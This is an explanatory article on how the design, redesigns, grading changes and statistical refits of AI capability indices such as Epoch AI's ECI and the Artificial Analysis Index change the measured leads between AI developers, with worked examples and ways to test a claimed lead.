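Much of the difference between CAISI's eight months and Epoch AI's four comes from what they measured. CAISI's figure is for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Epoch AI's is an average for the best open-weight model on each day. On the ECI, DeepSeek V4 Pro is behind Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released four days earlier. In Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K2.6 has 151.0 points and the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro has 149.2.

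DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind the frontier on the ECI when it came out, counting from when the frontier passed its score. This is close to CAISI's estimate. By the same measure, Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind. The two models are less than two points apart, but the frontier barely moved between August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 150 points, and November. DeepSeek V4 Pro is just below that plateau and Kimi K2.6 is just above it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 90% interval runs from 147.5 to 151.2, so it could be on either side of the plateau.

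The AI newsletter Interconnects criticised CAISI's choice of tests, arguing that a few benchmarks had a huge effect on the overall result. It cited PortBench, which is private to CAISI, and ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboards. Interconnects estimated that since DeepSeek-R1, the gap between open and closed models on the ECI has been roughly three to seven months.

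The objection to PortBench is reasonable because outsiders can't check a private test. But a private test may also reveal a real weakness if open-weight developers tune their models more heavily for public benchmarks. CAISI could best settle the matter by publishing the lag with and without each benchmark, which would show whether one or two tests produced most of it.

Interconnects also objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI use simple test set-ups. On coding tasks, for instance, a model can use a command line and a fixed amount of text, but not the software that developers train their models to use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. This could make a lead look larger or smaller, depending on whose models gain more from their usual software.

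CAISI used this approach again in its later assessment of GLM-5.2, which compares the overall capabilities of the best American and Chinese models over time and includes an appendix on the item response model.

### Leads and lags compared

The table lists the main results. "Yes" means the two models' 90% intervals overlap, and a dash marks averages, lags and scores published without an interval for each model.

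| Index | Date | Pair compared | Lead or lag | Intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 2023 to 2025, average | United States over China | 7 months | – |
| ECI | January to May 2026, average | Best model over best open-weight model | 8 points, 4 months | – |
| ECI, May edition | 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro over Kimi K2.6 | 7.8 points | Yes |
| ECI, September edition | 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro over Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 points | No |
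| ECI | 1 September 2026 | Anthropic over OpenAI | 0.8 points | Yes |
| ECI | 1 September 2026 | Anthropic over Moonshot AI (best Chinese model) | About 5 points | Yes, barely |
| ECI | 1 September 2026 | Anthropic over Google | 5.4 points | Yes, barely |
| ECI | 1 September 2026 | Anthropic over xAI | 6.3 points | No |
| ECI | 1 September 2026 | Anthropic over Meta | 7.3 points | No |
| ECI | Early September 2026 | OpenAI over Anthropic | 2 points | – |
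| CAISI's scale | April 2026 | US frontier over DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | – |
| AA Index v4.1 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 over GLM-5.2 | 9 points | – |
| AA Index v4.3 | September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | 0 points | – |
| AA Index v5.0 | Late October 2026 | Anthropic over OpenAI | 1 point | – |
| AA Index v5.0.1 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra | 8 points | – |

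## How much does the design of an index change the size of a lead?

A redesigned index can double one model's lead over another without either model changing. The AA Index provides the clearest examples. Artificial Analysis rescores its current models when it changes the tests, so readers can compare the gap between the same two models on consecutive versions.

### The same models before and after a redesign

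When Artificial Analysis updated the AA Index from version 3.0 to version 4.0 in January 2026, it replaced MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice academic questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) with GDPval-AA (professional work tasks), AA-Omniscience and CritPt. VentureBeat reported that the leading models had become too good at traditional tests for the results to separate them.

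According to Aigazine, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 on version 3.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70. On version 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro scored 48 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49, so Google's three-point lead became a one-point deficit.

The next redesign, in June 2026, changed the order at the top less but some of the gaps much more. For version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because it was saturated. It also moved three tests to newer versions:

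- GDPval-AA v2 lets a model take 250 steps on a task instead of 100, and uses a panel of AI judges.
- Terminal-Bench 2.1 replaced Terminal-Bench Hard, with higher limits on how long a model can work.
- τ³-Bench Banking, in which a model acts as a bank's customer service agent, replaced a similar test set in a telephone company.

The weight of agentic tests rose from 25% to 34%, mostly at the expense of the general category.

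The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's lead over five rivals on both versions, with the ECI for comparison. For version 4.0, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a score of 61.4, 1.2 points more than GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026) gave the Chinese model MiniMax-M3 55 and Kimi K2.6 54. The other version 4.0 scores, and the more exact 54.7 for MiniMax-M3, come from MEO Advisors' 7 June copy of the leaderboard. The ECI column uses Epoch AI's September data.

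| Rival | Lead on AA Index v4.0 | Lead on AA Index v4.1 | Lead on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.2 | 10 | 3.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 6.7 | 12 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 7 | 13 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.9 | 12 | 8.5 |

The redesign nearly doubled the lead over MiniMax-M3 and more than doubled the lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, but added only about two points to the lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model went from more than two points behind Kimi K2.6 to one point ahead. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI barely changed, and neither did Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5, which was about five points on both versions.

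Being open-weight doesn't by itself explain why some models lose more points on harder tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model from one of the richest developers, lost 11 points, about as many as MiniMax-M3, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro lost only 7 or 8.

### Did the new tests reveal the gap or create it?

One explanation for MiniMax-M3's larger deficit is that saturated tests had masked a real difference. The model scored 93% on GPQA Diamond and 83% on IFBench, so no rival could beat it by more than 7 points on the first or 17 on the second. Version 4.1 dropped IFBench and gave GPQA Diamond a weight of only 6%, so more of the index came from tests on which a better model could lead by a wider margin.

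The other explanation is that Artificial Analysis gave more weight to something MiniMax-M3 was comparatively bad at. MiniMax-M3 was already about 220 Elo points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the original GDPval-AA, which means losing about 78% of contests under the standard Elo formula. Giving more weight to such tests would widen the lead even if the old tests had been working perfectly.

Both explanations can be partly right. If saturation hid a general difference, MiniMax-M3 should also trail clearly on the hardest questions of the old tests, once the questions that every strong model answers correctly are removed. If the lead mostly reflects the new emphasis on agents, the gap should be small on these hard questions and large only on agentic tasks. Artificial Analysis has the models' answers to individual questions and could check this without running new tests.

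Comparing old and new versions of the same test also helps, because the skill tested stays roughly the same while the difficulty changes. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 121 Elo points on the first version of GDPval-AA (1890 against 1769) and by 107 on the second (1638 against 1531), so the upgrade did not widen the gap between these two models. The same comparison for MiniMax-M3 would be more useful, since its lead changed so much.

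The ECI provides another check because Epoch AI chose its benchmarks separately. A point on the ECI isn't equivalent to a point on the AA Index, but we can compare how far a third model is along the gap between two others, because that percentage stays the same if a whole scale is stretched or shifted. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 37% of the way from MiniMax-M3 up to Claude Opus 4.8 on version 4.0 of the AA Index, 17% on version 4.1 and 69% on the ECI.

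The ECI therefore supports a substantial gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax-M3. They are 10 points apart, and their 90% intervals don't overlap (155.6 to 159.8 and 143.4 to 150.5). But the ECI doesn't support the near-tie between Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M3 on version 4.1. Even if MiniMax-M3 were at the top of its interval, Gemini would be closer to Opus than to MiniMax-M3.

Most likely, MiniMax-M3 really was far behind, and Gemini's fall had more to do with the greater weight on agentic work. This is tentative because the ECI's mix of benchmarks is also a choice, and a mix with more agentic tests might give results that agree with version 4.1's.

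### From version 4.2 to version 5

Three more redesigns followed between September and October 2026. The table's last column shows the share of the index's weight that moved to different tests or to new versions of the same test.

| Version | What changed | Weight moved |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (September) | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, removed GPQA Diamond, changed most other weights | 34% |
| 4.3 (September) | Replaced τ³-Bench Banking with AutomationBench-AA, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 4.0 | 15% |
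| 5.0 (October) | Added FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond; removed GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam; halved GDP.pdf's weight; cut CritPt to its hard subset | 50% |

Artificial Analysis said it had held back changes to keep the index stable during major model launches, then brought some forward because the frontier was moving so quickly. None of the ten tests in version 3.0 remained in its original form by version 5.0, 13 months later.

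How much a redesign changes a lead depends on the weight it moves and on how the models compare on the tests involved:

change in lead = weight moved × (average gap on the tests that gain weight − average gap on the tests that lose it)

GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 points on version 4.3. Only 15% of the weight changed between versions, so Astra's average advantage must have been roughly 13 percentage points larger on the two new tests than on the two they replaced. Artificial Analysis reports a gap of 19.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which accounts for 1.9 points of the six-point lead.

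The same change removed Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra. Fable was first on version 4.2, and the two models tied on version 4.3 less than a month later. A reader who saw only the two rankings might have thought OpenAI had improved its model.

A lead can easily change by this much when half of an index's weight moves to new tests, as it did in version 5.0. The lead grows by 5 points if the average gap on the new tests is just 10 percentage points larger than on the old ones. The open-weight gap described earlier grew from 3 points to 12, which would have required a difference of 18 percentage points if the models compared had stayed the same.

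Claude Opus 4.8's lead over MiniMax-M3 can't be tracked to the latest version of the index, because Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.8* marks the Anthropic model as deprecated and lists no current score. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* gives that model 19 points on version 5.0.2, down from 44 on version 4.1. Not all newer models scored lower after the redesign. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 points on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5.0.

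Retiring old models saves money but removes the evidence needed to judge a redesign. Artificial Analysis could keep a small panel of models, including some that are no longer on sale, and publish their scores on both the old and new versions of the index. Readers could then see how much of a change in the gap between two developers came from changes in their models and how much came from changes in the tests.

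### Changing the graders

Scores can also change when an index keeps the same set of tests and weights. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the banking test and replaced the AI models that grade three other tests. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. That is more than the top developer's lead over the second on several versions of the index.

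Version 4.2 corrected another grading problem. The system that runs models' programs for SciCode had stopped them after 60 seconds, so it counted some slow but correct programs as failures. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds. Such corrections make the index more accurate, but leads measured before and after a correction aren't comparable.

### Splitting a benchmark in the ECI

The ECI has no hand-set weights, but someone must still decide what counts as one benchmark, and splitting a benchmark in two nearly doubles its influence.

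Suppose ten benchmarks have equal statistical weight, and a leader's results imply that it is 12 ECI points ahead on the one coding benchmark and 2 points ahead on each of the other nine. Its overall lead is about 3 points. If the publisher splits the coding benchmark into two similar halves, there are eleven results, and the lead rises to about 3.8 points. With three parts, it would be about 4.5.

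The fit would reduce this effect slightly if the smaller halves gave noisier results. But most of the coding advantage isn't noise. A model that is unusually good at coding will do unusually well on both halves, and the ECI's equation treats the two results as independent evidence that the model is more capable in general.

This can happen even if nobody deliberately splits a benchmark. The ECI data that Burnham analysed included the hardest tier of FrontierMath as a separate benchmark. It also included both OSWorld and OSUniverse, which test similar computer-use skills. If researchers release five tests of computer use and one of long-form writing, computer use will tend to have more influence on the index, even if nobody thinks it is five times as important.

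Psychometricians have the same problem when several exam questions refer to one reading passage. A pupil who misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. *Testlet models* add a term for what the questions in a group have in common, so the group counts for less than the same number of unrelated questions. An index could do the same for families of benchmarks, though someone would have to decide which benchmarks belong together.

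The AA Index avoids the problem more simply. Its weights have to add up to 100%, so Artificial Analysis can split a test's 10% into two parts weighted 5% each without giving the test more influence.

### Merging effort settings

In its newer tables, Epoch AI gives all of a model's effort settings the same ECI value. In the 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had 138.1 points. In the table with data to late May 2026, the same setting has 147.2, and so do the settings with reasoning. A reader who compared the two values without noticing this change would think the model had gained 9 points.

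A shared value is a reasonable way to describe what a model can do at its best. But if it uses the highest result on each benchmark, as the 2025 fit did, it can favour models tested at many settings. Suppose a model's true score is 50% at each of four settings, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best of the four results will average about 53%, while an equally good model tested once will average 50%.

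On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that difference corresponds to about 1.2 ECI points. If it occurred on every benchmark, the model with more tests would lead by about that much without being any better. Epoch AI's May table lists at least six settings for Claude Opus 4.6, while a smaller developer's model may have only one or two.

A model's highest results on different benchmarks may also come from different settings. More reasoning sometimes lowers a score, so a model's best coding result might come from medium effort and its best mathematics result from high effort. The merged value would then describe a model that always used the better setting for each task, which a customer would have to find by trial and error. Artificial Analysis scores each setting separately, so its leading score always comes from one setting that a customer can choose.

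Choosing each developer's best model has a similar effect. If two models from one developer are equally capable and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher estimate will be about 1.1 points too high on average. A developer that releases many similar models therefore has a small advantage over one that releases a single model.

### How new data change old leads

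When Epoch AI refits the ECI, past leads can change as well as current ones. The table shows GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over other developers' best models released before 28 May 2026, first with the values Epoch AI published at that time, then with its September values.

| Developer | Best model | Lead by May values | Lead by September values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
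| Meta | Muse Spark | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 7.8 | 10.7 |

OpenAI's lead over Google grew from less than 3 points to more than 7, and Google fell from second place to third. The models are the same in both columns, and only the data and the statistical method changed.

Part of the change comes from GPT-5.5 Pro, whose value rose by more than two points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark fell by 2.0 and 2.6. Most other models released in 2026 moved by less than one point, so the scale as a whole was fairly stable. But a comparison between developers depends on only two values, and some of the values compared here were among those that moved most.

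The revision is smaller for the ordinary GPT-5.5 than for the Pro version. The ordinary version's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.6 points in the May values and 4.1 in the September values. OpenAI was ahead in every case, but no single estimate would have reliably shown by how much.

These changes currently mix the effect of new results with the effect of the Bayesian model. Epoch AI could separate the two by refitting the September data with the old method, which would show the effect of new results, and the May data with the new method, which would show the effect of the Bayesian model.

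### Separate scores for mathematics and software

The size of a lead also depends on the proportions in which an index combines subjects. Epoch AI publishes domain-specific ECI scores for software engineering and mathematics, which don't depend on those proportions. If a developer leads a rival in both subjects, changing the number of coding or mathematics benchmarks in the general index is unlikely to reverse its lead there.

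Domain scores use fewer benchmarks, so one unusual result affects them more. Comparing the size of a lead in mathematics with one in software also requires care. Even if both scales set the same two anchor models 20 points apart, those models may differ much more in one subject than in the other. A 5-point lead would then represent a different amount of improvement in each subject, although the order of the models within each subject would still be meaningful.

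In Artificial Analysis' results, the order of the models can change with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.2% on GDP.pdf, which tests professional questions about long documents, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. But Sol was six points behind Fable on version 4.3 of the general index. A law firm that mostly needed answers about long documents would have had little reason to follow the general ranking.

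### What the ECI's robustness checks cover

The checks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, such as refitting the index without random groups of benchmarks, support the ECI's overall trend but provide weaker evidence about leads. Errors in individual estimates partly cancel out in a trend because it averages over many models, whereas a lead depends on only two and can change considerably when the benchmark on which one of them is exceptional is removed. Testing a lead in the same way would require calculating the gap between those two models in every refit and reporting how often it stayed above zero.

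Removing every benchmark on one subject is a harder test of a lead than removing benchmarks at random. If a third of the pool measures coding, most random removals will still leave plenty of coding benchmarks. Removing all of them would show whether a developer's lead depended on coding.

### Why broader indices tend to be less stable

Adding more varied tests to an index may not make it more reliable. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) compared multi-task benchmarks to elections, with the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. They found that the more the tasks' rankings of the models differed, the more easily changes that should have been irrelevant altered the overall ranking.

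"Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks" examines seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. In both groups, benchmarks with more diverse tests had less stable rankings of models. This makes sense for an average, because changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each wins some of the tests, and that is more likely when the tests cover different skills.

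Combining rankings has a further weakness, related to Arrow's impossibility theorem in voting theory. Adding a third model can reverse the order of the other two. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, so A has the better average rank. Then add model C. On the first three tasks the order is A, B, C, and on the other two it is B, C, A. A's average rank is now 1.8 and B's is 1.6, so B takes first place even though A still beats B on three of the five tasks.

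A weighted average of fixed scores doesn't have this problem, because C's results aren't used to calculate A's or B's score. The AA Index is mostly an average of this kind, but it includes an Elo-rated test. In the ECI, a third model can affect the gap between two others by changing the estimated difficulties of the benchmarks they took.

Despite the trade-off, an index need not be limited to similar tests. A narrow coding index may give a very stable ranking but be a poor guide to performance on legal work. An index that covers both is likely to have less stable leads when developers specialise. Publishing the separate results is more useful than choosing tests that happen to agree.

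### How to test a claimed lead

A reader can test a lead on a weighted average by leaving out one test at a time. If the lead is L, the test's weight is w and the leader's advantage on it is g, the lead without that test is

(L − wg) / (1 − w)

Dividing by 1 − w makes the remaining weights add up to 100% again. The table shows this calculation for GPT-6 Astra's position on version 4.3 of the AA Index, using the published scores from September.

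| Test left out | Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | −0.8 | 4.5 |
| GDP.pdf | −0.8 | 6.1 |

Removing either test would put Fable ahead of Astra. Astra stays ahead of Sol in both cases, though about a quarter of that lead depends on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The ECI's public code makes an equivalent check possible, which is to refit the whole index without each benchmark in turn. Closely related benchmarks should also be removed together, since leaving out one coding test may change little if four others remain.

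The next step is to vary the weights within limits a reasonable person might accept. In version 4.1, AA-Omniscience made up 12% of the index, with 8% for accuracy and 4% for avoiding hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.6% of the questions correctly and MiniMax-M3 answered 15.0%. But MiniMax-M3 attempted fewer than a third of them, and its hallucination rate was 16.1%, compared with 35.9% for Opus.

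With the official weights, the test adds about 1.7 points to Opus's lead. Putting the whole 12% on accuracy would raise the overall lead from 12 points to about 14, and putting it all on avoiding hallucinations would lower it to about 8. The size of the lead depends on how much one minds wrong answers, but changing how the 12% is split can't by itself put MiniMax-M3 ahead. If the lead were only one point, a much smaller change might be enough to erase it.

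Comparisons also need to fix the effort setting. Someone choosing a model should compare settings that cost about the same per task, as well as the highest settings. On version 4.1, Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by one point but cost $1.78 per task, compared with $0.99 for GPT-5.5.

Finally, the same models should be compared on a second index from around the same date. Claude Opus 4.8 is a point ahead of GPT-5.5 on the AA Index and about a point behind it on the ECI, so neither leads on both. MiniMax-M3 is slightly ahead of Kimi K2.6 on the AA Index but three points behind it on the ECI. Claude Opus 4.8 is far ahead of both of these models on both indices. This agreement is useful evidence, but weaker than agreement between two fully independent tests, because publishers often use some of the same benchmarks.
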